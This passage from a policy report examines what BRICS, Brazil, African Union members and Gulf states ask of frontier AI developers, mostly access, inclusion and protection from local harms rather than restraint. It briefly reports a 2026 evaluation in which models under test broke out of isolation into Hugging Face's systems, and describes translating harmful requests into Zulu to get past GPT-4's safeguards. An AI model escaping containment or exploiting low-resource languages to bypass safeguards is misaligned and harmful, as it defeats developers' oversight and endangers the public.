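The declaration comes closest to urging restraint in its call for global governance to "mitigate potential risks and address the needs of all countries", quoted in TASS's *Global AI governance must address needs of all nations* (2025). These risks could include loss of human control, but they could equally be job losses or biased software. The paragraph contains no request for developers to address them.

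### The New Delhi summit of September 2026

India chaired BRICS in 2026. In May the group's foreign ministers could not agree on a joint statement because they were divided over the war in Iran, so India published a *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026) instead. The dispute was evidently not about AI. According to NDTV, the document committed members to carrying out the Rio statement on AI. It also called for cooperation to make AI resources more accessible, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*.

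The leaders did agree on a declaration when they met on 12 and 13 September. It recognised AI's "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development, as Zhang (2026) reported in *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*. It also called for access to AI, particularly for the Global South, and promised digital skills and a workforce ready for the future; these points all concern access.

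The text El Ciudadano published as *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026) asks for developing countries to have a greater role in global decision-making of every kind, presumably including decisions about AI.

The declaration also mentioned safety and security and recognised that AI carries risks. But it offered "no restraint on frontier development", according to MK (2026) in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, a column in the Indian newspaper *The Pioneer*. By then the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower progress so that safety work could catch up, so the BRICS leaders asked less of frontier developers than those two executives did.

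MK wanted India to ask for a temporary pause that outsiders could verify, with independent evaluators inside the companies and agreed capability levels that would trigger more tests or a halt. India would ask at the same time for wider access and public computing, since a pause alone would preserve the lead of American and Chinese companies. The proposal shows that the idea of bundling a pause with access was available to the summit's host, but the Indian government had not publicly argued that some technical progress might need to slow down.

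South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, came closer to demanding restraint when, in a speech at the summit, he called for an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI (Metelerkamp, 2026, *Ramaphosa urges caution on AI advancements, echoing developers*). His proposal would be a demand for restraint if the mechanism could test models before release and developers had to cooperate. If it only reviewed published research, it would add little to what the International AI Safety Report already does.

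Ramaphosa also supported China's plan for AI cooperation within BRICS, according to *Ramaphosa Backs China's Brics AI plan, warns against risks* (Patel, 2026). *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that representatives of members' parliaments again backed fair access to AI for the Global South when they met in October.

### A developer state at the table

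BRICS adopts its texts by consensus, so China can block any sentence it opposes. A demand for outside inspectors at frontier developers would apply to DeepSeek and Alibaba as well as OpenAI. Complaints about concentrated power are much easier for China to accept, because most readers will assume they refer to American companies.

The call for open-source AI particularly suits China, since Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models. At the New Delhi summit, President Xi Jinping proposed an open-source AI community for BRICS countries. *BRICS को AI का ओपन सोर्स देगा चीन* (2026), an article in the Hindi newspaper Jagran, describes this as a response to American restrictions and notes that India had yet to reply. China had already set up a China-BRICS AI centre by the time of the Rio summit, according to Sun's (2025) article for Chinese state television, *BRICS leaders issue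 landmark statement on global AI governance*. A country that builds its hospital software on a Chinese model has a reason not to demand limits on the model's developer.

China's membership makes the BRICS texts weaker evidence of what Brazil or South Africa would ask for on their own. Ramaphosa's speech went further than the declaration, as one would expect if members had weakened the text to reach consensus.

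But China probably does not explain most of the gap. Brazil did not make frontier safety a priority at the G20 either. India left restraint out of the declaration at its own AI summit, where the pressure to soften the text seems more likely to have come from Washington than from Beijing. China Daily's *BRICS pivotal in formulating AI rules* (2026) presents addressing the development gap and the digital divide as main tasks for the group, and Brazilian or Indian officials would be unlikely to disagree.

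### Brazil's AI bill

Brazil has gone further at home than in either group. Its AI bill (No. 2338 of 2023) sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to people's lives and fundamental rights, and sets stricter rules for riskier systems. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024, after senators proposed nearly 200 amendments (Brasil de Fato, 2024).

The hardest argument was about disinformation. According to Brasil de Fato, the senator in charge of the text removed parts of the passages requiring AI systems to respect the integrity of information, to win the opposition's agreement. The dispute fits Lula's speeches, where the danger he describes is that technology companies will distort Brazilian democracy.

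The bill has moved slowly since then. It went to the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, in March 2025, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). A special committee held 12 public hearings between May and September that year, which the digital-rights organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2025) has summarised. In late May 2026 the Chamber had still not voted, and a columnist in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) expected the bill to return to the Chamber's agenda together with a government bill to set up the system of regulators. The columnist feared that the law would create the uncertainty it was meant to remove.

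The Senate's version does impose duties on developers of the most capable models. A developer of general-purpose AI would have to make a preliminary assessment of its risks. If the model posed a "systemic risk", the developer would also have to describe it, document its tests and record any dangers it could not remove, all before selling it in Brazil. These duties are closer to a demand for restraint than anything in the BRICS texts.

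There are three reasons not to expect too much from Brazil's AI bill. It defines systemic risk by a model's effects on fundamental rights, so a regulator could spend its time on discrimination and never ask about biological weapons. Much of what it requires is documentation. And it exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, so it would not have covered the July 2026 evaluation in which OpenAI's models, still being tested, broke out of isolation and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

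### What Brazil wants from data centres

Brazil's offer to data-centre companies shows what the government asks for when it has something to trade. In September 2025 it created a special tax regime, Redata, by provisional measure, a decree that takes effect at once but expires unless Congress turns it into law. Redata suspended federal taxes on data-centre equipment, including import duty on machines not made in Brazil.

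In return, companies had to reserve 10% of their computing capacity for the Brazilian market and spend 2% of the value of their tax-free equipment on research and development in the country. They also had to use clean or renewable electricity and very little water. The first two conditions are demands for access, and the others protect against local harm.

Brazil could have added a fifth condition requiring operators to report large training runs, or to let Brazilian officials check which models they were training. It did not, although it was already giving up tax revenue and imposing other conditions. Such a rule might have sent some investors to Chile or Texas, but the government accepted that risk for its conditions on water and electricity, so the omission is fairly good evidence of its priorities.

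### From regulating companies to restraining risk

Brazil's campaign against the power of technology companies could restrain frontier AI developers by accident. Google and Meta both run large online platforms and train AI models, and a regulator that has learned to investigate their platforms may find it easier to investigate their AI development.

The campaign could also increase AI risk. Lula wants AI to be less concentrated, which means more companies and countries would have powerful systems. That would add to the competitive pressure to cut corners on safety and give inspectors more laboratories to watch. AI development would probably be easier to slow down with three frontier developers than with thirty, though having only three would be worse for Brazilian sovereignty.

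A Brazilian rule could reduce risk abroad only if it changed the model that a developer sells everywhere. Conditions on market access could do this. Suppose a developer earns $300 million a year in Brazil after costs, and Brazil requires safety tests and repairs that cost $100 million. If a separate version for Brazil would cost $150 million, the developer's cheapest way to stay is to test and repair the worldwide model. If the tests and repairs cost $500 million and a separate version costs even more, the developer leaves Brazil.

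Other states can change that result by copying the rule. If a second country with an equally valuable market adopts the same requirement, the developer would lose $600 million a year by leaving both, but still pays the $500 million only once. This works for tests but not for a long halt. A one-year halt, at the invented cost of $40 billion used earlier, would require more than 130 markets like Brazil's to take part.

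Brazil has successfully used access to its market as leverage over a social media company. In August 2024 a Supreme Court judge suspended X, Elon Musk's platform, across the country after it defied court orders to block certain accounts and failed to name a legal representative. X paid its fines, appointed a representative and blocked the accounts, and it was back online in October. The fines came to only about $5 million, so losing its Brazilian users probably did more to make X comply.

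The European Union has applied the same mechanism to frontier AI. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies that sell the most capable models there to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, which in the EU's code of practice include loss of control. No other jurisdiction in Schwab and colleagues' sample had made evaluation a legal duty. Brazil often follows European rules, as with its 2018 data protection law, and its AI bill borrows the idea of risk tiers. It could also copy the EU's duties on frontier models, which would extend rules that developers already have to meet in Europe to a market of more than 200 million people.

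The United States might punish Brazil for regulating American technology companies. In July 2025 President Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, mainly over the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro but partly over court orders to American social media companies. He also ordered an investigation into Brazil's digital trade practices. Two months later President Lula signed a law to protect children online and sent Congress a bill to curb the market power of large platforms.

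## What the African Union and its members have asked for

The African Union sets common AI policies for its 55 members, but each member signs its own data-centre deals and writes its own laws. A promise in a union document may therefore be a poor guide to how Kenya or Rwanda bargains.

### What the union wants from outsiders

African ministers adopted the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) in Accra in July. It asks development partners (foreign governments and agencies that give aid) to help Africa use AI in farming, health, education and adapting to climate change. It also asks them to help member states build datasets, computing power, skills and research. But the union wants most of the investment to come from African governments and companies, so that Africans control the results.

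In April 2025, ministers and officials from 52 African countries signed the Global AI Summit on Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) in Kigali, Rwanda. Most of its commitments begin with "We shall", so they are worded as promises rather than requests, but African governments can't keep them alone. The largest, a $60 billion fund, depends on public, private and philanthropic money.

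A year later the union's Peace and Security Council, which deals with wars, coups and terrorism, made its own list in *Communiqué PSC/MIN/COMM.1339 (2026)*.

| What they want | Strategy (2024) | Kigali declaration (2025) | Peace and Security Council (April 2026) | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Foreign aid and a regional fund | A $60 billion fund | An African fund for AI | Access |
| Compute | Help in building it | Affordable high-performance computing | More investment | Access |
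| Skills and research | Training and partnerships | Stronger PhD programmes | A centre of excellence | Access |
| Technology | Partnerships with companies that have advanced AI | Open models and datasets | Technology transfer and source code | Access |
| A voice | A larger role in global AI governance | A council to shape Africa's place in the AI economy | Joint African positions in global talks | Inclusion |
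| Protection | From bias, disinformation and job loss | For privacy and African data | From cybercrime, disinformation and misuse in conflicts | Local harm |
| Limits on frontier developers | Possibly, through an ethics board | None | None | Restraint |

The request for source code is the hardest to classify. The council wants disclosure "to ensure digital catchup", which makes the request a demand for access, although inspectors could also use the code to check how a developer trains and controls its models. As with open models, publishing the code could even increase catastrophic risk.

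### The $60 billion fund

Sixty billion dollars would be a lot for African AI, but five big American technology companies are expected to invest about that much in a single month of 2026. There is no public record of anyone committing money to the fund. In April 2026, a year after the Kigali summit, the Peace and Security Council was still asking the African Union Commission, the union's executive, to speed up the creation of an African fund for AI.

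It was also not clear who would run the Kigali fund. Officials missed two dates for naming the members of the Africa AI Council, which was supposed to oversee the fund, and the council's structure and powers were still unclear in mid-January, according to News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026).

Proposals for other funds have multiplied in the meantime. At a forum in Nairobi in February 2026, the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme announced a plan to raise up to $10 billion by 2035 (*African AI initiative seeks to mobilise up to US$10 billion*, 2026). In October the two organisations met to move the plan "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026). iAfrica reports that East African ministers have proposed a regional fund. In November the bank's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, suggested another $10 billion fund to anchor a wider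 $50 billion effort (Whitehead, 2026, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*).

If the Nairobi plan raised all its money and spread it evenly over ten years, it would provide $1 billion a year, or about 70 cents per African. A foreign company that offered one country a billion-dollar data centre would match a year of the plan's spending on the whole continent. A government short of money would find it hard to risk losing such an offer by demanding safety tests.

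### A few words about catastrophe

Catastrophic risk takes up very little space in these documents. In the strategy's clearest reference to it, the union recommends that its commission lead African participation in debates about "future planetary and existential risks of AI". The union is asking for Africans to be included in these debates, but it doesn't propose a position for them to take.

The strategy's main list of risks covers energy and water use, bias, privacy, job loss, disinformation and the misuse of indigenous knowledge. Its safety section defines a safe system mostly as one that keeps intruders out and prevents data breaches, so a secure model could meet that definition even if it pursued goals its developers didn't intend.

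The drafters had come across material on worse dangers. They took their categories of threat from an annex to a paper that the British government published before the Bletchley summit, and the main paper has a section on loss of control. They also described one way an AI error could cause a war. A military system wrongly predicts an attack, so a government raises its alert level. Its rival does the same, which seems to confirm the prediction. To address military risks of this kind, the union proposes an expert group, more research and a larger African role in international talks.

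The African Union came closest to asking for restraint in AI development when it proposed a regional AI Ethics Board. The board would review applications from research groups that want to build "novel, large-scale AI systems" that could significantly affect African societies. If OpenAI had to apply to the board before training a model, the proposal would be one of the boldest demands made by any group of states without frontier AI developers.

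The drafters probably didn't have that in mind. They didn't explain why a company in California would apply, whether the board could refuse, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. The board makes more sense as a check on research in Africa. The schedule for 2025 and 2026 includes an advisory board and centres of excellence, but not the ethics board.

The Kigali declaration is vaguer still. The ministers who signed it took note of the results of the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits and endorsed a panel of African scientists to study AI's risks and opportunities. The panel could one day warn governments about frontier models, but the ministers did not ask anything of the companies that build them.

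### The Peace and Security Council

The African Union's Peace and Security Council is where one would expect African governments to raise frontier AI as a security threat if they saw it as one. At its first meeting on AI, in June 2024, the council was mostly enthusiastic about the technology. In *Communiqué PSC/PR/COMM.1214 (2024)*, it asked officials to use AI for early warning of conflicts, mediation and cybersecurity, and told members to push for equal access for developing countries. It also called for the "urgent development of a Global Compact on Artificial Intelligence", but did not say what the compact should contain.

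Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, who chairs the commission, took a darker tone in March 2025. He warned ministers that terrorists were already using AI and that, left unchecked, it would worsen existing threats through disinformation, cyberattacks and even autonomous weapons (Youssouf, 2025, *Statement of H.E. Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, Chairperson of the Commission*). The council called for a common African position and an African charter on AI, according to Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence*. Morocco's foreign minister later proposed African systems for monitoring and rapid response, mainly to counter manipulated information (APA News, *Morocco advocates AI for peace and security*).

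These dangers come from people who misuse AI, and most are local. The council is right to take them seriously, since drones and online hate speech already contribute to African wars. But these dangers lead to requests for better police, better software and rules for armies much more often than to requests for safer frontier models.

The April 2026 meeting fits the same pattern. Dersso and Habu (2026), in *From Optimism to AI Realism*, see it as the start of the council's move from enthusiasm to realism. They work at Amani Africa, a research group in Addis Ababa that follows the council closely, and they wanted ministers to go further on autonomous weapons, data centres' water and power needs, job losses and biometric surveillance. Loss of control is missing from their list too, so its absence from the communiqué probably reflects more than diplomatic caution.

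After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July, the union's work on AI and security kept its earlier focus. It called on countries to include AI-driven threats and online abuse of women in their plans on women, peace and security (Whitehead, 2026, *African Union Calls for AI Threats and Online Abuse of Women*). The council had already met on AI and technology-facilitated violence in March. AI governance was on the agenda, along with maritime security and terrorism, when the council met its European counterpart in November (allAfrica, 2026).

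Members also take their own positions in other forums. For example, the Democratic Republic of Congo has made a statement on AI at the UN Security Council, and Sierra Leone has signed the Paris Declaration.

### Kenya, Rwanda and South Africa

Kenya has the best claim to speak for Africa on AI safety. It was the only African country, and the only developing country, to help found the international network of AI safety institutes. Kenyan staff have helped with the network's joint tests, including those in Kiswahili.

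This work is also relevant to catastrophic risk. A UN scientific panel warned in November 2026 that AI models can be less safe in African languages, allAfrica (2026) reported. In 2023 researchers at Brown University got past GPT-4's safeguards about half the time by translating harmful requests into Zulu and translating the answers back. Anyone with translation software could do the same, so weak safeguards in an African language can help an attacker in Europe or America. If Kenya required models to pass safety tests in Kiswahili before companies sold them there, it would protect people in other countries as well as Kenyans.

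Kenya hasn't made that a condition of its AI deals. In May 2024, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion package for Kenya that included a geothermal-powered data centre, a model for Swahili and English, and training. In 2026, Nairobi hosted the forum that launched the $10 billion plan and then, in May, a summit where AI was the main topic. An article about the summit was titled *Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure* (Ndege, 2026).

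Rwanda has been more open about using responsible AI to attract business. According to the African Union's strategy, Rwanda's 2023 policy aims to make the country Africa's AI laboratory and a champion of responsible AI. Rwanda signed the Bletchley Declaration and hosted the Kigali summit. In February 2026 it reached a three-year agreement with Anthropic to use the company's models in health, education and government, which also gave Rwandan developers training and usage credits. A reputation for responsibility evidently helps a small country win access. A request that Anthropic let outsiders test the models first would have been better evidence that Rwanda wanted restraint.

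South Africa had the most prominent forum, as chair of the G20 in 2025. Leaders at the Johannesburg summit backed an AI for Africa initiative to provide more computing power, training and data. They also endorsed a voluntary framework on critical minerals that encouraged countries to process the minerals they mine. South Africa had AI and minerals on the same agenda, but it used both to pursue development. China attended the summit, but the United States boycotted it, so there was little chance of winning a promise from the most important developer state.

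President Ramaphosa's call in September 2026 for independent evaluation of AI was a real change. Two months later he visited Silicon Valley. A key outcome was a plan by South African entrepreneurs, which he supported, for a R100 million (about $6 million) venture capital fund (Whitehead, 2026, *Ramaphosa Backs Planned R100m AI Startup Fund After Silicon Valley Visit*). Supporting start-ups is compatible with independent testing, but so far South Africa has pursued testing only in speeches.

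### Minerals, data and votes

There is no record of any African government making minerals, data or votes conditional on safer AI, though some have bargained hard for other things.

The Democratic Republic of Congo mines roughly 70% of the world's cobalt. It suspended exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas that October, both to raise the price. In December it signed a partnership that gave American companies better access to its minerals, and it sought investment and help in ending the war in the east. The government is fighting rebels who, according to UN experts, have Rwanda's support, and it will use its leverage to improve security before it asks for tests of AI models developed in California.

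Congo's minerals may also be less useful for bargaining over AI than they seem. Cobalt goes mainly into batteries. Tantalum, which Congo and Rwanda both produce, is more relevant because manufacturers use it in server components. But if Congo cut off supplies, Rwanda could sell more, and smugglers already carry ore across the border. The two countries would have to cooperate, but Congo was one of only three African Union members, along with Tanzania and the Sahrawi Republic, that didn't sign the declaration in Kigali.

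Data has more to do with AI, but the disputes over it have been about privacy and money. In December 2025 Kenya's High Court temporarily blocked the sharing of health data under an aid agreement with Washington. The Peace and Security Council wants data to stay in Africa to protect sovereignty and secure a fairer share of the benefits. A government could ask a developer for safety tests in return for access to its data, but frontier developers already have enormous amounts of text from elsewhere and may not need the deal.

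If Africa's 54 UN member states vote together, they need only 11 partners to block a General Assembly resolution that requires a two-thirds majority, since blocking one takes 65 votes when every member state votes. But these resolutions can't force a developer to do anything, and African governments first have to agree on what they want. The African Union's Peace and Security Council asked in June 2024 for a common position on AI to be prepared quickly, and in April 2026 it was still asking the African Union Commission to finish it.

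Acting together would help members even more when they set conditions for access to their markets. The union's strategy puts Africa's combined GDP at about $3.4 trillion, roughly one and a half times Brazil's. Suppose a developer earns $300 million a year in Brazil, as in the earlier invented example, and the same share of GDP in Africa. It would then earn about $450 million a year across Africa, but only about $8 million in the average member country. The developer would pay for $100 million of safety tests to stay in Africa, but it would leave an average member country that demanded them alone.

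Even the figure for the whole continent overstates Africa's leverage, because fewer Africans are online. Africa has less than 1% of the world's data-centre capacity, according to News Ghana, so many governments and businesses rely on foreign cloud companies. A ministry that threatened to expel its provider might have nowhere else to run its services.

Governments can use their own spending on AI as leverage without a continental agreement. The African Union's strategy recommends standards for public procurement, and a health ministry could refuse to buy a model unless independent experts had tested it. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, took this approach at an AI safety summit in November 2026. Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a developer's models in an emergency, she replied that it had to be "a condition of the sale", allAfrica reported. Such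 a switch would protect Barbados without slowing anyone's research. If Barbados can ask for this with fewer than 300,000 people, Nigeria, with more than 200 million, could ask for at least as much.

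## What the Gulf states have asked for

The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar have more of what frontier developers need than India, Brazil or the African Union's members do. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* describes American AI companies as eager for the Gulf's abundant capital and energy. If any non-developer state has enough leverage to make restraint a condition of a deal, it is one of these three.

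So far the Gulf states have mostly wanted chips. In late 2023 the Biden administration effectively barred the sale of Nvidia's best chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, fearing they would end up in China. The ban halted or delayed some of the region's biggest projects, according to *Trump's AI thaw*, from the European think tank ECFR. Chinese companies then offered the Gulf states AI platforms with few or no limits on their use, but Gulf officials preferred American technology.

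President Trump was much more willing than President Biden to sell chips to the Gulf states. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Vice President JD Vance made clear at the Paris summit in February 2025 that the new administration would drop its predecessor's focus on safety. In May, the administration announced that it would rescind the Biden-era chip quotas, and Trump toured the Gulf. The Gulf states were therefore bargaining with a government that had little interest in imposing safety conditions.

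Gulf rulers also hope that Washington will defend countries that are important to Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Semafor's *Gulf states bet on AI investment to secure US backing*, which quotes the analyst Steven Cook calling AI "the mother of all insurance policies". A Gulf state that annoyed Washington by demanding safety tests would risk losing US protection as well as its chips.

### Chips promised and chips delivered

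The largest project is a campus in Abu Dhabi, planned to hold five gigawatts of data centres, which the UAE and US presidents unveiled on 15 May 2025. G42, the Emirates' main AI company, is building it with American partners. The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, the local branch of OpenAI's data-centre project. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the computing power is reserved for big American cloud companies and other approved providers. The Emirates would therefore host the computing power more than use it.

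When Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited the White House in November 2025, Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Hours later the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 for Humain, less than 6% of that number, and the same amount for G42 (Hancock 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*). Elon Musk also announced a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain.

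The Emirates got far better terms in July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a US export rule, lets Emirati government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42 buy advanced AI chips without a licence. The same applies to eight American companies operating there, including OpenAI and xAI. The Commerce Department also intends to look favourably on applications involving MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company.

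Qatar made its deal on 23 November 2026. Washington agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), where "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence". Qatar's national AI company, Qai, can have up to 100,000 of them, and the other 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate.

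| State | What Washington agreed to | What had arrived or was running |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | A five-gigawatt campus (May 2025); up to 35,000 chips for G42 (November 2025); no licences for approved buyers (July 2026) | A first batch of chips for G42 before July 2026; the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE still only expected in late October |
| Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 chips for Humain (November 2025) | AMD chips in service by September 2026; about 27,000 Nvidia chips planned in phases from late 2026 |
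| Qatar | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 (November 2026) | Qai was installing some chips in October 2026, before the deal |

The figures in the middle column are upper limits, and the companies still have to order, pay for and install the chips. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) notes that G42 also has less talent and capacity than its American rivals. Of the 84 megawatts of computing power that Humain is planning with Nvidia in Saudi Arabia, 50 are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

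Still, the ceilings are large. A recent Nvidia chip can do roughly the work of two and a half H100s, so 35,000 of them would equal about 5% of the computing capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and Qatar's 300,000 would equal about 44%. No government in Africa or Latin America has an agreement close to this size. Washington's main offer to other countries is the American AI export programme, which it set up after Trump's Gulf tour.

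War has slowed construction. In March 2026 Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, damaging two Amazon data centres in the Emirates. A month later Iran's armed forces named Stargate as a target. AI investment evidently did not deter Iran, whatever its effect on relations with Washington. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), which summarises a Reuters investigation, reports that the Emirates now plans to replace the single campus with smaller, fortified sites, some possibly underground.

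Both countries are still pursuing their data center projects. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September, in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), that work on the Abu Dhabi project has continued and that Humain still plans more than six gigawatts of capacity and wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors. But a host country has less leverage to ask investors for anything else when it has to reassure them about missiles.

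### The conditions were about security

Governments attach two kinds of condition to AI chips. Security conditions keep chips and models away from thieves and rivals, for example by requiring guards at a data centre or banning resale to China. Safety conditions concern what the developer does, and might require outside tests of a model, disclosure of the results or a limit on the size of a training run.

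| Condition | Kind | Who wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| No diversion of chips to unauthorised users | Security | Washington; the Emirates pledged to prevent it |
| Checks on who is renting computing power | Security | Washington; the Emirates agreed to help strengthen them |
| Limits on physical and remote access in Qatar | Security | Washington |
| G42 and Core42 to become American companies by 6 April 2027, or reapply for approval | Control | Washington |
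| Outside tests, disclosure of results or limits on training | Safety | Absent from the July 2026 rule and the Qatar announcement |

The July rule is the best evidence because it is a legal text. It does not require anyone to test a model, disclose a danger or limit training. Other companies in the Emirates can apply for the same treatment, and officials will consider American national security, foreign policy and each company's record of complying with export rules.

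The Qatar evidence is weaker, since a press release need not list every term. But the release specifically mentions "rigorous security requirements" and doesn't mention safety. Qatar reached this agreement four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so its negotiators had a recent example of what could go wrong.

Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* observed that the administration had not yet disclosed crucial terms of the original May 2025 deals, and perhaps had not settled them. A contract that neither government has published could contain a safety clause. However, both governments like to publicize their deals, and an Emirati negotiator who had secured outside testing of OpenAI's models would have had good reason to mention it.

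Security conditions can also reduce catastrophic risk. If someone steals a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its developer can't monitor the stolen copy or shut it down. Checks on customers could also reveal who is renting enough chips for a large training run, and a safety inspector would want the same records. But OpenAI could meet every security condition in the Gulf while training a model that nobody outside the company had tested.

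The Emirates has benefited from having fewer of these conditions. Leber and colleagues argue that the July rule removed the safeguards on earlier shipments, including limits on remote use by Chinese companies, and made it harder to protect model weights. They found no new Emirati security commitments in return. But Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, told the Aspen Security Forum that the change would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

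Washington has since closed part of the gap. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This should also apply to G42, because the July rule left such restrictions in force for approved buyers. The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, again because of fears about diversion.

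The Gulf states have also signed wider agreements that cover security. On 15 November the Emirates and Qatar joined the San Francisco Declaration, which India also signed. It proposes five working groups, on policy frameworks, AI adoption, supply chains, security hubs and resilience, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact as Nvidia crisis clouds* (2026). No group appears from its title to be about testing frontier models, though the policy group could take up the subject. Bahrain has signed the Paris Declaration.

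Two Emirati developers, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, which trains Falcon, signed voluntary safety commitments about their own models at the Seoul summit in 2024. People in Abu Dhabi are therefore familiar with safety conditions, but asking OpenAI to accept a binding one would be a much bigger step.

### What the sovereign funds want

Gulf funds have bought shares in several frontier developers. MGX, for example, has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and government use of AI, while funds in the region were reportedly discussing a role in a new $20 billion to $30 billion financing round (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

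An investor could seek safer development by asking for a board seat, voting its shares, or refusing to pay until the developer accepts a contract requiring outside tests. It is not known whether any Gulf fund has tried this. Investors negotiate such terms in private, so the lack of public reports is only weak evidence that none has.

When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its stake in Anthropic in 2024, the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala bought about $500 million worth of shares, but they carried no voting rights. The prospect of further investment may give Gulf funds more influence. In a memo that leaked in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that it could give the funds some soft power over the company. But the demand that worried him was for access, in the form of data centres in the Gulf.

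American law also limits what a fund can ask for. The US government reviews foreign investments for security risks, and a foreign state that wanted a board seat or inside information about a frontier model would attract more scrutiny than one that only wanted profits. In 2025 the White House was working on a faster review process that would probably help Gulf funds, according to AGSI, a research institute in Washington. A fund that had just been approved quickly would have a reason not to make demands.

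### How hosts and investors can increase the risk

Investors usually want a company to grow quickly. Suppose a fund owns 1% of a developer worth $1 trillion and expects its $10 billion stake to grow by 40% a year. A six-month halt would cost the fund about $1.8 billion in growth, while outside tests that cost the developer $200 million would cost the fund only $2 million. The fund would strongly oppose the halt but could easily support the tests, which might also protect it from an expensive accident.

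A government ought to see this differently from a fund manager. The Emirates produces roughly $550 billion a year, so a catastrophe that cost it 50 years of output, as in the earlier illustration, would be a loss of $27.5 trillion. If the halt cut the chance of catastrophe by one in 15,000, it would be worth $1.8 billion to the Emirates. A ruler who believed the warnings about AI should therefore not be deterred by the fund's loss alone. The possible loss of chips and military protection is a bigger obstacle. A fund manager whose job is to earn returns may also never calculate what the halt is worth to the country.

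Hosting can also bring dangerous capabilities sooner, because more chips let a developer train larger models earlier and try more experiments. That leaves less time to find out how those models behave and to build safeguards. More computing power also speeds up some safety research, but it doesn't speed up the work of parliaments, courts and inspectors.

The size of this effect depends on how much compute the Gulf adds. At 3.3-fold growth a year, the world's AI compute grows by 10% in around a month. If Gulf sites permanently raised the total by 10%, developers would therefore reach any given amount of compute about a month earlier. If the sites doubled the total, they would reach it seven months earlier. Some safety tests take only weeks, so even a month could matter.

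Hosting chips in the Gulf may add little to the world's computing capacity as long as chips are the bottleneck. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a chip in Abu Dhabi would otherwise have gone to Texas, so hosting changes where the chips are and not how many exist. If developers have chips but lack power or buildings, a Gulf site lets them use hardware that would have sat idle. Gulf money can also pay for larger orders, which encourages manufacturers to expand.

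Some of the Gulf's chips will run existing models rather than train new ones. The US Commerce Department advertised the Abu Dhabi campus as a way to serve users quickly, since almost half the world's people live within 3,200 kilometres of the Emirates. Answering users' questions is less dangerous than training a more powerful model. But if OpenAI serves its Indian customers from Abu Dhabi, it can use more of its American chips for training, and the customers' payments help fund the next model.

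Gulf money may also increase the number of competitors. MGX recently put more money into a data centre near Paris built around the French developer Mistral. Leber and colleagues interpret this investment as a way to keep options open outside the American and Chinese industries. It is sensible for Abu Dhabi, but it adds another company that any future agreement to slow down would have to include.

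### Could a host demand inspections or an off switch?

Unlike an ordinary investor, a host country can turn off the electricity. The Emirates could use a law, a land lease or a power contract to impose the reporting and inspection duties that Abungu, Malonza and Adan proposed for host countries. The same document could give the Emirates the right to shut down a model that failed agreed tests.

Inspection is the easier request, but it requires people who can tell a dangerous training run from a harmless one, and the developer's permission to see enough of the work. Washington might object, because its security conditions are partly meant to keep outsiders, such as an Emirati official asking to examine OpenAI's training code, away from chips and models. The American and Emirati governments could address this by choosing inspectors they both trust, perhaps from the American or British government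 institutes that already test models. Inspectors could also start by checking power use and the number of chips running together, which show the approximate size of a training run without exposing the model.

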